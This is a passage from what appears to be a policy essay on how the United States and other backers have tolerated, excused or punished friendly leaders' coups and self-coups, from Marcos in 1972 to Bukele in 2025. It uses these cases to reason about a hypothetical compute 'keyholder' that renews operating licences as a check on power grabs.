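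Goldsmith also found that countries that received more economic aid were less likely to hold competitive elections after a self-coup. By contrast, Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that after ordinary coups since the Cold War, countries that depended on aid held elections sooner. They also found that most successful ordinary coups before 1990 installed a leader durably in power, whereas most of those since then led to competitive elections. They attribute much of this change to international pressure.

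One plausible reason for the difference is that a self-coup gives donors no obvious point at which to stop aid. A coup brings in a new government, so other states have to decide whether to deal with it, whereas a self-coup leaves the president, the ambassadors and the aid agreements in place. Aid that donors might have used as leverage against a general then helps to pay the president's supporters. However, Goldsmith presents the analysis as illustrative, and the causation could run the other way if donors give more to leaders who were never going to hold a fair election.

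Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis with data on self-coups from 1945 to 2024, also found that leaders who held on to power through self-coups lasted longer than leaders who took power in coups. Foreign leniency might contribute, but the finding can be explained without it, because a sitting president already has a party, a budget and an army used to taking orders.

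*Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) reports that some Western donors and regional organisations have laws that suspend aid after military coups, but most of them have no equivalent for self-coups. When a partner's president closes the legislature, officials in those donor countries can therefore treat the matter as ordinary diplomacy. American officials did this with Tunisia, cutting military aid slowly and only by half after 2021.

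### An American law against aid after coups

The United States has the best-documented rule for punishing coups, Section 7008 of its annual foreign aid spending law. The provision has origins in the 1980s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) sets out its wording and history. Section 7008 bars the United States from directly financing a government after a military coup or decree has removed the country's "duly elected head of government". It also covers a coup or decree in which the military "plays a decisive role".

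Whether the law applies depends on what the military did and on whether the fallen leader was "duly elected", a term the law does not define. It does not cover a typical self-coup, however violent, because the head of government is still in office. Grewal wants Congress to extend the law to leaders who enlarge their own powers, and the Congressional Research Service lists civilian leaders who bypass term limits among the cases Congress might consider adding.

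Section 7008 covers less aid than its wording suggests. In practice it mainly suspends military assistance that the State Department runs. It does not mention the Pentagon's budget, but Pentagon programmes to train and equip foreign forces generally stop too, because a separate law forbids them from providing aid that any other law prohibits. Support for elections and democratic transitions can continue. Congress has also allowed exceptions for humanitarian aid, some health programmes, counter-narcotics work and anti-terrorism assistance, and officials can redesign other programmes so that the money does not go to the government.

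The law sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place. But once the secretary of state has applied it, the restriction stays until the secretary reports to Congress that a democratically elected government has taken office. Because the decision is hard to reverse, officials have a reason to hesitate even when they are willing to apply some pressure.

Congress softened the law in the budget for fiscal year 2023. The secretary may now waive the restriction for a particular programme by certifying that doing so is in the national security interest. The stated purpose was to make the law's use more consistent and transparent. This seems reasonable, because officials have less reason to avoid calling something a coup if the word no longer means losing every useful programme. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024.

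### Five coups and the word "coup"

The treatment of five coups since 2009 shows how much room the law leaves. In each of them soldiers removed a sitting leader.

| Coup | Official American position | Effect on aid |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 2009 | A coup, but not a "military coup" | Suspension outside Section 7008 |
| Egypt, 2013 | No determination | Temporary suspension of some military cooperation |
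| Thailand, 2014 | Section 7008 applied | Restrictions until after the 2019 elections |
| Niger, 2023 | Section 7008 applied after 76 days | Restrictions still listed in 2026 |
| Gabon, 2023 | Section 7008 applied | Restrictions with a waiver for maritime security, until after the 2025 elections |

In Honduras, soldiers arrested the president and forced him into exile. The State Department called this a coup d'état but said it was not a military coup, citing "complex" factors that included the approval of the legislature and the courts. The relevant law, Section 7008, was then titled "military coups", which Congress later changed to "coups d'état". American officials still suspended aid, but gradually, apparently to influence negotiations over a settlement, according to Devex, a news service on international development. Because they had not invoked Section 7008, they could restart programmes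 when they chose.

A friendly keyholder could easily use the reasoning from the Honduran case to excuse a self-coup. A president who has packed the supreme court can obtain a ruling that closing the legislature was lawful, and the keyholder could then cite it and call the situation complex. Sometimes the situation would in fact be complex, which makes the excuse hard to rule out in advance.

In Egypt the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, during mass protests, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The State Department did not formally say whether this was a coup, and the law set no deadline that would have forced it to. The Council on Foreign Relations says the aim was to preserve the broader security relationship. From fiscal year 2014 onward, Congress made an exception to its own law for this important partner, allowing funds for Egypt despite Section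 7008, subject to conditions.

Thailand is the best evidence that a friendly relationship isn't always enough to prevent a penalty. It was a treaty ally, and its army took power less than a year after the coup in Egypt, under the same American president. This time the United States applied the law and kept the restrictions for about five years. Egypt may have escaped because it was harder to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations advises officials to ask whether any other country could replace a partner, and gives as one example a country that controls a route linked to a vital trade passage such as the Suez Canal. For a keyholder, this would mean that the size of *L* matters more than friendship.

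Niger was also an important military partner and hosted American forces and bases. After General Abdourahmane Tchiani overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023, American officials tried to negotiate terms for a transition and kept cooperating with the junta. They applied Section 7008 after 76 days. The junta drew closer to Russia, forced American troops to leave and repeatedly put off elections. Niger's neighbours had also imposed harsh sanctions and threatened to invade, so the American decision may have made little difference. Officials could still conclude from the episode that penalising a partner drives it towards a rival.

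In Gabon, soldiers seized power after President Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for 56 years, was declared the winner of a disputed election. The United States applied Section 7008, then used the new waiver to continue maritime security assistance. The coup's leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, won the 2025 presidential election by a wide margin, and the United States lifted the restrictions.

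These decisions don't seem to use "duly elected" consistently. The State Department applied the law in Gabon despite the disputed election. When soldiers overthrew Niger's president in 2010, it noted that he had extended his rule "extrajudicially", which suggested that he no longer counted as duly elected. It had said that the 2013 re-election of Zimbabwe's president did not reflect the will of the people, and it did not call the army's removal of him in 2017 a coup. That decision mattered less because other laws already barred the aid in question.

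In Niger, the president's illegal extension of his term did not trigger Section 7008, but it helped to excuse the soldiers who removed him in 2010. A self-coup can weaken a leader's claim to protection against a later coup, but it has little other effect under that law. American officials still suspended aid after the 2010 coup, as they had in Honduras.

The United States withheld something in all five cases in the table, if only briefly and in part in Egypt, which is a reason not to read the list as simple favouritism. It may have done so partly because the law existed, even where officials avoided using it. Officials also took trouble to avoid a formal finding, which suggests that the law constrains them once they make one. However, the five cases are well-known examples, not a random sample. In other cases, such as the Chadian army's takeover in 2021, officials never used the word "coup".

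### How long a decision takes

Some delay in declaring a coup is sensible. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that declaring one too early can cement an unstable attempt, while declaring it late or never can look like acceptance. There was a case for waiting in Niger, where the deposed president was under house arrest and might still have returned to office. This argument is weaker in a self-coup, where there is no ousted president to restore.

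The guide recommends that officials work out within a week whether Section 7008 applies and explain their position publicly within a month. After the coup in Burkina Faso in January 2022, the United States took 25 days to decide, during which it tried to use its remaining programmes as an incentive for a return to civilian rule. In Pakistan in 1999, according to Devex, the Clinton administration invoked an earlier version of the law three days after General Pervez Musharraf took power. This was largely symbolic because most American aid to Pakistan had already stopped in 1990, and quick decisions may be easiest when they have little effect.

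These delays could matter a great deal under an expiring operating licence, depending on its length. With three-day licences, a keyholder that moved as slowly as the United States did in Niger would sign about 25 renewals before deciding. With a three-month licence, and a self-coup that began the day after a renewal, a keyholder moving at the same pace would decide about two weeks before the next renewal was due, so it would sign none in the meantime. Shorter licences would help only if the keyholder could also decide faster, or if it were willing to refuse renewal while it was still deciding.

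### Which restrictions remain

In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed six countries under Section 7008: Niger, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Burma (Myanmar), Mali and Sudan. Sudan had been on the list since 1989. A 2026 guide from the Council on Foreign Relations lists the same countries except Guinea.

Guinea probably left the list because it held an election. Mamady Doumbouya, the special forces captain who overthrew President Alpha Condé in 2021, won the presidency in December 2025, amid criticism of how the vote was run. The United States publicly congratulated him. If the election did end the restriction, Guinea's case is much like Gabon's, where the man who took power by force also stayed in power and the penalty ended after he won an election.

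Many self-coup leaders could easily pass this test. Some win elections comfortably once they control the broadcasters and have imprisoned their main opponents. A keyholder that promised to resume signing after "democratic elections" would have to judge whether the elections were fair while it still had trade and security interests in the country. In Guinea and Gabon, the leader had also been in power long enough that many diplomats would have thought it pointless to refuse to deal with him.

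### Leaving the trigger to the government bound by the rule

The law is a weak commitment to act because the State Department both decides whether Section 7008 applies and manages the relationships that a finding would damage. An official who wants to protect a partnership can legally postpone a decision or interpret an undefined term in the partner's favour. The official may do so sincerely, since most coups have some complicating feature. A treaty that obliged keyholders to refuse licences after a "self-coup" would have the same weakness if each keyholder could decide for itself whether one had taken place.

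Giving the decision to legislators might not help much. Congress tightened Section 7008 after Honduras, but it also made the exception for Egypt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, congressional pressure has at times pushed presidents to take a firmer line, as with Myanmar in 2021. Legislators are less involved than diplomats in the daily business of an alliance, so they may put a lower value on *L*, but they also represent the districts where the weapons and chips are made.

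An expiring licence improves on Section 7008 in one respect. Section 7008 takes effect only when an official acts, so American aid to Egypt could continue without a finding. Under an expiring licence, somebody would have to sign for access to continue, and a legislature or a newspaper could ask who had signed and why. A keyholder could also resume signing a week after refusing, without having to certify that democracy had returned. Because refusal would be less drastic than invoking Section 7008, officials might be readier to refuse, but they might also relent sooner once the leader offered them something.

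Regional organisations have tried firmer rules. The African Union's charter on democracy is legally binding and defines unconstitutional changes of government broadly. It provides for suspending the offending state, and gives those responsible six months to restore constitutional order before they face sanctions such as travel bans and asset freezes. Coup leaders may not stand in the elections held to restore constitutional order. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014* attributes much of the decline in African coups over that period to clear penalties that regional organisations enforced, and suggests that these may have deterred many more coups. The coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon all came later, so any deterrent effect has weakened.

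NATO, whose members are among the likelier keyholders for advanced compute, has no such rule. Its founding treaty affirms a commitment to democracy but contains no provision on coups, and the alliance took no action during coups in two member states, Greece and Turkey. A defensive alliance has a strong reason not to suspend a member, particularly if a rival would welcome the dispute. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's more general finding that a state can often remain in an organisation after breaking its democratic commitments.

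With an automatic trigger, a keyholder would not have to decide to stop signing, but someone would still have to decide when to start again. The African Union's rule barred Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, from standing in the election meant to end military rule. He ran anyway and won, and the African Union lifted its sanctions.

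## When have great powers tolerated or backed a friend's power grab?

Sanctions data show how often governments punish power grabs, but not what officials knew beforehand or why some chose to do nothing. Declassified American papers show both for the Philippines in 1972, when the elected president, a US ally, shut down Congress and began to rule by decree. For recent cases, the evidence is mostly public statements by backers, meaning foreign states that supply a government with arms, money, technology or protection. These statements give only the reasons a backer was willing to admit.

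### The Philippines, 1972

Ferdinand Marcos became president of the Philippines in 1965, and the constitution required him to leave office in 1973. The United States relied on its large bases there, including Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay, during the Vietnam War.

Marcos asked for American support more than two years before he declared martial law. In February 1970, after violent student protests, he told the American ambassador, Henry Byroade, that he might have to impose it, and asked whether Byroade would "stand behind him". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reported this to President Nixon in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Marcos also wanted faster deliveries of helicopters and ammunition, and at one point mentioned $100 million. Byroade tried to steer him towards land reform and social programmes.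 Nixon wrote in the margin that he doubted this would work.

In January 1971 Byroade took the question to the White House. *How Marcos Kept his Martial Law Plans a Secret* (Ariate and Reyes, 2021) quotes the record of the meeting. Nixon said he would back Marcos "to the hilt" so long as Marcos was preserving the system against people who wanted to destroy it, but would not support anyone trying to become a military dictator. He accepted that Marcos would have motives besides the national interest, and said the important thing was to keep the Philippines "from going down the tube".

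Nixon's promise had a condition, but he did not say who would decide whether Marcos had met it. Marcos later justified martial law by citing the threat from communists and other rebels. According to an American assessment quoted in Canvas' *US NSA takes note of Martial Law*, he probably acted partly because he was unsure he could legally stay in power after 1973. By the same assessment, the communists could not yet overthrow the government, but might have been able to in another five years if nobody checked them. The United States went on supporting Marcos, although if the assessment was right, he had gone well beyond what Nixon had agreed to support.

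American officials had plenty of warning. In August 1971 the opposition senator Benigno Aquino told the embassy that Marcos was becoming a dictator and meant to stay on after 1973. In its report, reprinted in *A Lesson in "Good News" Reporting* (2009), the embassy added that Aquino could be "prone to exaggeration". Two weeks later Marcos told Byroade that he would retire in 1973 unless conditions in the country made it impossible to leave in good conscience. In May 1972 he asked again whether the United States would support him, or at least not oppose him. According to a footnote in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Philippines to the Department of State* (1972), Byroade "mumbled" that the American position had not changed, and said he hoped Marcos would not find martial law necessary.

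On 12 September Aquino brought the embassy a leaked plan for martial law. Byroade did not believe him, but asked Marcos about it two days later. Marcos said he had no such intention under present circumstances, but would act promptly if, for example, someone assassinated a top official. Eight days later gunmen fired on the car of the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile. Enrile said in 1986 that the ambush was fake, but insisted in his memoir that it was real.

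By then Byroade had a copy of the proclamation from an informant close to Marcos. Ariate and Reyes say he received it on the evening of 20 September, while *Did A Marcos Lie Today?* (2018) gives the 19th, so he had two or three days to use it.

Byroade went to see Marcos on the 20th and said he was speaking only as a friend. He warned that George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in the coming election, would present a military takeover in the Philippines, carried out with American equipment, as proof that Nixon's foreign policy had failed. Nixon would be upset, he said, and the United States might not be free to help when it wanted to. Marcos replied that he had made no decision, although planning was "at an advanced state". Byroade had no instructions from Washington and threatened no particular penalty. The only pressure he could apply was the prospect of embarrassment for Nixon at home, which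 in the keyholder's sum is part of *N*, the benefit of being seen to uphold the rule.

Soldiers began arresting Marcos's opponents on the night of 22 September. The next day Kissinger told Nixon that he expected "no direct serious problems for US security and economic relations", at least in the short term (quoted in the Inquirer's *Kissinger's advice on martial law*). Byroade soon recommended that the United States make no public statement of support and quietly carry on business as usual.

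### What Washington could have withheld from Marcos

The United States supplied Marcos with weapons, aid and food, and it could refuse him. By February 1970 it had turned down his requests for $450 million in loans over three years. It mostly kept supplying him after he declared martial law. The document summaries in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–12* show that in April 1973 Nixon approved a programme to help reorganise Manila's police. In early 1975 the United States met most of a Philippine request for weapons to fight insurgents. The White House approved a cut in aid later that year, but the cut is not linked to martial law in the summary.

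The bases largely explain this. According to the preface to the published records, American officials did ask whether Marcos was the best man to lead the country, but "from the U.S. point of view". Marcos knew how much the bases mattered to the United States. In mid-1972 a newspaper he owned ran a headline saying that they must go. When Byroade complained, Marcos assured him that his own views had not changed and suggested postponing the negotiations until early 1973. By letting a partnership appear to be in danger and then rescuing it, a leader can raise his partner's estimate of *L*, the cooperation the partner would lose by opposing him.

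Marcos also had something to offer American companies. In August 1972 the Philippine Supreme Court had ruled against American ownership of private land, which worried investors with about $1 billion in the country. Shortly before martial law, Marcos told Byroade that the court should correct its decision. Once he could rule by decree, he gave the investors relief himself. Byroade welcomed the result but would have preferred the court to do it, because a decree would look to the opposition like proof that the United States supported martial law. The exchange is close to the one in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, in which leaders who answer to fewer people can grant concessions in return for less. Whether or not Washington wanted a dictatorship, it wanted several things that a dictator could deliver faster than a congress and a court could.

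The United States continued to value the bases. In 1979 the Carter administration, which had made human rights a theme of its foreign policy, agreed to a $500 million aid package in return for their continued use. In February 1985 the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 163* (1985) still called access to them "of prime importance" and described the alternatives as much more expensive and less satisfactory.

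It is uncertain whether American opposition would have stopped Marcos. He had the army, and the embassy expected Filipinos to react with "resigned acceptance". But he asked at least three times what the United States would do, which suggests the answer mattered to him. If the Philippines had depended on three-month operating licences, about ten renewals would have fallen due between his first question and his proclamation. At each renewal, Washington would have known of a threat to the constitution but would have had no breach to punish.

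South Korea gave much less notice. On the evening of 16 October 1972, less than a month after Marcos acted, its prime minister told the American ambassador that martial law would begin at seven the next evening. President Park Chung-hee would dissolve the National Assembly, close the universities and censor the press, according to Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon. With a day's notice, the United States had time to draft a statement but not to agree on a penalty, and American troops stayed in the country. The United States had done more than tolerate power grabs in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA helped to overthrow elected leaders.

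### Chad, 2021

Idriss Déby, who had ruled Chad for 30 years, died in April 2021 from wounds that the army said he received while fighting rebels. The constitution made the speaker of the National Assembly interim president. Instead, a group of generals suspended the constitution, dissolved the assembly and put Déby's son Mahamat in charge. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this a succession crisis that some also consider a military coup.

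France was the most important backer. It ran its military operation against jihadists in the Sahel from Chad's capital, and in 2019 its aircraft had bombed a rebel column advancing against Déby. So it could have withheld air support, intelligence, training, money or its approval. It knew what was happening, because the generals announced it on television.

Jean-Yves Le Drian, the French foreign minister, defended the arrangement, saying that the speaker had declined the post and that the security situation was exceptional. President Emmanuel Macron went to the funeral three days after Déby's death and promised that France would not let anyone threaten Chad's stability or integrity. The following week, after security forces had killed protesters, Macron said that he supported an inclusive, democratic transition and not a dynastic succession. But Macron had already given the new leader the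 French backing he most needed. The generals had promised elections within 18 months but later extended the transition by two years. Mahamat Déby won a presidential election in May 2024.

The French had a serious argument, since rebels were advancing and many people could have died if the army had collapsed. A keyholder whose partner's army ran on AI would face the same argument, and switching off that army's computers in the middle of a war could be a terrible thing to do. But France treated Mali differently. When Colonel Assimi Goïta carried out his second coup there in May 2021, France suspended joint operations with the Malian army for about a month, even though Mali was also fighting jihadists. Chad had the more capable army and was the more dependable host, so France had more to lose by offending it.

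The partnership that France protected lasted less than four more years. Chad ended its defence agreement with France in November 2024, and the last French troops left in January 2025. France probably set *L* too high in the keyholder's calculation, as any government might if it assumes a grateful leader will stay grateful.

### Tunisia after 2021

In July 2021 Kais Saied, who had won Tunisia's presidency in a free election, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He cited the constitution's emergency article, although it required parliament to remain in session. He then ruled by decree, dissolved parliament and introduced a new constitution that greatly strengthened his office. The Council on Foreign Relations uses this as its example of a successful self-coup.

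European governments saw all of this as it happened, and they had considerable economic leverage. The European Union was Tunisia's largest trading partner and a major donor, and the country badly needed foreign loans. European officials called for a return to parliamentary government but did not impose sanctions. Grewal describes how the United States slowly halved its military aid.

The Europeans made their more important choice two years later, in July 2023, when the president of the European Commission went to Tunis with the prime ministers of Italy and the Netherlands to announce a partnership. Saied's police had arrested many of his leading opponents a few months earlier. The partnership offered €105 million for border control and migration and €150 million for the Tunisian budget, with up to €900 million more if Tunisia agreed a programme with the International Monetary Fund. The stated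 reasons were economic stability and the fight against people smugglers. Tunisia had by then become the main departure point for migrants crossing to Italy.

A backer that tolerates a self-coup at first may later have new reasons to support the leader. In 2021 the Europeans stood to lose fairly little by putting pressure on Saied. By 2023 he controlled a coast that mattered to Italian elections, and *L* had gone up. A keyholder that keeps signing while it waits for a better moment to refuse might likewise find that it has more to lose by refusing later.

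European aid did not make Saied compliant either. In October 2023 he rejected part of it as charity, and Tunisia sent back €60 million. Saudi Arabia had made refusal easier by promising Tunisia $500 million in loans and grants that July.

### El Salvador, 2025

On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's Legislative Assembly abolished presidential term limits, according to LatinNews' *US backs El Salvador's abolition of term limits* (2025). The assembly also lengthened the term from five years to six. President Nayib Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats. Bukele had already won a second consecutive term in 2024, despite a constitutional ban, after loyalist judges allowed him to run.

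This was democratic erosion by a lawful vote, without soldiers shutting down any institution. Bukele was also extremely popular because his campaign against gangs had made the country safer. A foreign government that wanted to overlook the erosion could easily do so, and the United States went further and defended the change. An Associated Press report in Newsday quotes the State Department as saying that the assembly was democratically elected and that it was "up to them to decide how their country should be governed". The department rejected any comparison with the region's dictatorships, and Bukele published the American statement of support.

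The United States knew of accusations against Bukele. In September 2025 Senator Tim Kaine and twelve other members of Congress wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to protest (Office of Senator Kaine, 2025). They pointed out that American federal prosecutors had accused Bukele and his advisers of offering gang leaders impunity in exchange for political support, and warned that any despot in the region could now buy American backing "for pennies on the dollar".

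In return, El Salvador cooperated on migration. In March 2025 it had agreed to hold more than 200 people deported from the United States, mostly Venezuelans, in a high-security prison for a few million dollars. The Biden administration had made a similar calculation less openly. It criticized Bukele at first, and in 2021, after his party replaced the judges of the constitutional court, it moved some aid from state bodies to civil society groups. Later it kept largely quiet while El Salvador helped slow migration north.

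The United States had considerable leverage in theory. Salvadorans in the United States send home money worth around a quarter of El Salvador's annual output, and the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States has the largest vote, had approved a $1.4 billion loan programme in February 2025. But taxing or blocking remittances would have hurt ordinary families far more than Bukele. A compute veto might have the same problem if it shut down hospitals and banks along with the government's own systems.

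In July 2026 Bukele's party confirmed him as its candidate for the 2027 election, which could give him a third consecutive term (Human Rights Foundation [HRF], 2026).

### Russian, Gulf and Chinese backers

Some of the West's rivals also protect useful partners, and do so more openly than Western governments. In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled Belarus since 1994, claimed 80% of the vote in an election he had plainly rigged. Huge protests followed, and workers in state factories and at the state broadcaster went on strike.

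Vladimir Putin congratulated Lukashenko the day after the vote. Later that month, citing the two countries' treaty obligations, he announced he had formed a reserve of Russian police officers at Lukashenko's request, to be used if the unrest got out of control. In September he promised a $1.5 billion loan. Russian television staff also went to Minsk to fill in for strikers. Russia could have withheld all of this, along with the cheap energy Belarus depended on.

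Less than two weeks before the election, Lukashenko's security services arrested 33 Russian mercenaries and accused them of plotting unrest. Russia rescued him anyway, because a popular uprising next door was worse for Putin than a difficult ally. In the model's terms, *B* was negative, and a keyholder in Russia's position would have kept signing. The rescue also left Lukashenko far more dependent on Russia, and in February 2022 Russian forces invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory.

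The stand-in broadcasters did on a small scale what Forethought fears AI could do. A ruler whose own people stop cooperating can survive if someone outside the country supplies replacements. A foreign government that kept renewing the licences for a usurper's AI workforce would be doing roughly what Russia did for Belarusian television.

Gulf states and China have more often replaced support that Western governments withdrew or considered withdrawing. Within days of Egypt's 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised about $12 billion, several times the annual American aid that Washington was debating whether to suspend. In 2017 Cambodia's government had the courts dissolve the main opposition party. The United States and the European Union withdrew their support for the next year's election, and China supplied polling equipment for it. China usually explains such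 help by saying that it does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

These backers publish few of their internal papers, so it is much harder to know what they were told in advance or whether they argued about it. Russia, for example, may have had a diplomat like Byroade whose telegrams no outsider has read.

### How the stated American position changed in 2025

For decades American officials at least claimed to oppose power grabs by friends, and critics could hold them to that. In 2025 the government dropped part of that claim. On 17 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats not to comment on foreign elections unless there was a clear and compelling foreign policy interest in doing so. Messages after an election were to congratulate the winner and, where suitable, mention shared interests. Diplomats were to avoid judging whether the vote was fair or legitimate,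 or how democratic the country was.

El Salvador's assembly voted to end term limits two weeks later, and the State Department praised the process as constitutionally sound. The United States also continued to comment on other countries' politics, threatening Brazil with tariffs in the same month for prosecuting its former president.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025 also called for dropping what it called a misguided experiment with lecturing Middle Eastern partners, especially the Gulf monarchies, into giving up their traditional forms of government. The United States would welcome reform from within but would not try to impose it. Yet the strategy also accused European governments of censorship and suppressing political opposition. Taken together, these statements imply that the United States would criticize how other governments rule only when doing so serves some other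 American purpose.

The change has some merit. The old position produced a great deal of hypocrisy, and a Gulf monarchy that has never held a national election for its ruler is not grabbing power by continuing as before. But the stated position is part of *N* in the keyholder's calculation, because excusing a friend hurts officials who have publicly promised to defend democratic rules, but not those who have promised only to congratulate the winner.

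The United States has followed its new policy in 2026. It congratulated Mamady Doumbouya, the coup leader who won Guinea's election at the end of 2025, as the July instruction prescribes. The Council on Foreign Relations says in its 2026 guide that competition from China, Russia and other adversaries has led the United States to emphasize democracy and human rights less. The Council also advises officials to act on early signs of democratic erosion, when American leverage is strongest. In El Salvador, the United States expressed support at that stage.

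A later administration could withdraw the instruction as easily as Rubio issued it. For a veto meant to last decades, how easily a keyholder's policy can change matters as much as the policy itself. A country that accepted the United States as a keyholder in 2024 would have been relying on a government with rather different policies by the end of 2025.

### Why these cases may mislead

These cases are not a random sample. People remember Marcos because he ruled for about 13 more years and because American archives contain Nixon's promise. A president who sounds out an ally, is refused and gives up the idea leaves at most a telegram, and no scholar counts him as a failed usurper. The Philippine case would look like a quiet refusal if the record stopped at the end of 1970. Marcos raised the idea of martial law in February 1970, Byroade discouraged it, Washington declined to lend him more money,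 and nothing happened that year. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether Washington had dissuaded him, because one of his own generals also claimed to have talked him out of it.

Successful power grabs are also easier to remember than failed ones. Alongside Tunisia's self-coup, the Council on Foreign Relations lists three that failed or were reversed, in Senegal, Peru and the Gambia. A backer willing to go along with an attempt that collapsed within hours may never have had to say so.

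Some of the backers also had little chance of changing the result. Bukele had the support of most of the public and nearly every member of the assembly, so an American statement of disapproval was very unlikely to restore term limits. A government that sees no chance of stopping a power grab will tolerate it even if it strongly objects, so these cases may make backers seem more indifferent than they are. Some governments that tolerated a self-coup in the past might oppose one if a compute veto gave them a better chance of stopping it.

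That excuse is weaker for the United States in 1972 or France in 2021. Marcos wanted American arms and money and kept asking for approval. Chad's generals were fighting a rebel army while French aircraft were based in their capital. Each backer could have made a threat that the leader would have taken seriously, but neither did.

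## When have foreign governments acted against a friendly leader's power grab?

In May 1993 the United States made such a threat to Guatemala, and the president who had provoked it lost power within a week. This is the best evidence that a government with a veto over something valuable might use it against a partner. Peru's president had made a similar power grab a year earlier and stayed in office for eight more years, so comparing the two cases gives some idea of when foreign pressure works.

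### Guatemala, 1993

On 25 May President Jorge Serrano dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court, suspended constitutional rights and censored the press. He was facing mass protests and a possible corruption trial. The army supported him at first.

The United States could withhold aid or trade benefits. The next day, the State Department announced that Guatemala's whole $67 million aid programme was at risk, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy*. Guatemala also benefited from the Generalized System of Preferences, which lets poorer countries export some goods to the United States without tariffs. Local business groups said that losing this benefit could eliminate 100,000 jobs in a country of 9 million people.

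The trade threat was available largely by luck. American law let the government withdraw these preferences from countries that abused workers' rights, and unions and human rights groups had petitioned against Guatemala every year since 1988. Officials rejected the first four petitions despite detailed evidence that trade unionists had been murdered. They accepted the fifth in August 1992, after more than 100 members of Congress demanded it. Observers expected the next decision on 1 June 1993, a week after Serrano closed Guatemala's Congress and while his self-coup was still under way. The State Department said Guatemala would probably lose its preferences unless it restored democracy.

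Business leaders who had supported authoritarian rule in the past began pressing officers and officials to reverse course within hours of the threat, according to press reports at the time. *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (2009), from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, says that the United States cut off economic aid within four days, the European Community followed a day later, and Japan a few days after that. The army then forced Serrano out and tried to install his vice-president, Gustavo Espina. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, repeated the trade threat, and two days later the army and Espina gave way. Congress chose the human rights commissioner, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president. Washington never had to carry out the threat, and Guatemala kept its trade preferences.

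Guatemalans themselves had done much to resist Serrano's coup. Court employees blocked the Supreme Court building when Serrano tried to swear in new judges, and the electoral tribunal refused to help him replace the constitution. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *The Coup Was Military, After All* (1993), describes this resistance and argues that the army's high command led both Serrano's coup and his removal. Martínez (1993), in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, thinks Serrano played a larger part in initiating the coup, but that the army had little to lose by supporting him and was always ready to abandon him.

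If the army was already hedging, the first trade threat may only have hastened its decision. The second threat seems more likely to have mattered, because the army had chosen Espina and tried to keep him. Guatemalans protested against him too, but the generals had ignored many protests before.

### Peru, 1992

Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992, suspended parts of the constitution and sent troops into newspaper offices and television stations. By the next day the United States had suspended $164 million in economic aid and $39 million in military aid, according to *The United States and Peru in the 1990s* (McClintock, 2000). It acted faster and withheld more money than it later did in Guatemala. Canada, Germany and Spain also cut aid, and the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank announced they were suspending loans.

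US Secretary of State James Baker also said that if Peru restored constitutional democracy, "we can reembrace the Peruvian nation and people", as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Peru Is a Tough Call For US Policymakers*. Fujimori badly wanted a bridge loan of about $1 billion, which would clear Peru's overdue debts and make it eligible for new lending. The loan would not go ahead without American participation.

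Fujimori at first offered a plebiscite on his own rule and refused to hold elections for a constituent assembly. On 18 May he flew to a meeting of the Organization of American States (OAS) in the Bahamas and promised those elections. The ILD, a Peruvian research institute run by his adviser Hernando de Soto, helped prepare the announcement. Its account, *Picking up after Fujimori's 1992 coup*, says that one aim was to avoid sanctions, and that foreign ministers wanted the new body called a "congress" so that Peru would seem to be restoring its legislature.

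This was a real concession, but Fujimori remained president, and *The Permanent Coup* (2005) describes the result as a mostly unmonitored transition that he directed himself. He set electoral rules that suited him, and most of the main traditional parties boycotted the vote. The OAS foreign ministers then declared their discussion of Peru closed.

Meanwhile, Fujimori was taking over the courts. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) gives the dates of the OAS missions and of his decrees. The first mission was in Lima from 20 to 23 April, and on the 23rd he removed 130 judges and prosecutors. The second came on 4 and 5 May, and on the 5th he issued a decree that allowed the police to hold terrorism suspects incommunicado for 15 days and removed forced disappearance from the penal code. The diplomats were concentrating on elections,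 which Fujimori did hold.

### Why the same act had different results

More than 75% of Peruvians approved of Fujimori's actions in polls, and the army strongly supported him. Cameron (1998), in *Latin-American Autogolpes*, attributes the different outcomes in Peru and Guatemala to how threatened people felt. Peru was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that many people feared could win, whereas Guatemala's rebels were nearly beaten. Cameron argues that the sense of threat affected public opinion, the unity of the army and the strength of the foreign reaction. He adds that Peruvian officials deliberately exaggerated the danger.

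The type of pressure differed too. An aid cut mainly hurts a government's budget, but losing trade preferences would have hurt Guatemalan exporters, who had influence with the army. By mid-April 1992 neither the United States nor most Latin American governments wanted trade sanctions against Peru. Washington was impressed by Peru's free-market reforms and wanted Peru's help against cocaine and the Shining Path. Japan accepted Fujimori's reasons for the coup. Peru's dissolved Congress had declared Vice-President Máximo San Román the lawful president, but McClintock found no sign that any foreign government seriously considered dealing with him instead.

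The new Clinton administration held up the loan over human rights, but it went through in March 1993. By 1994 Peru was receiving more American aid than any other Latin American country. When Fujimori's majority passed a law in 1996 that let him run for a third consecutive term, the American position was "no comment".

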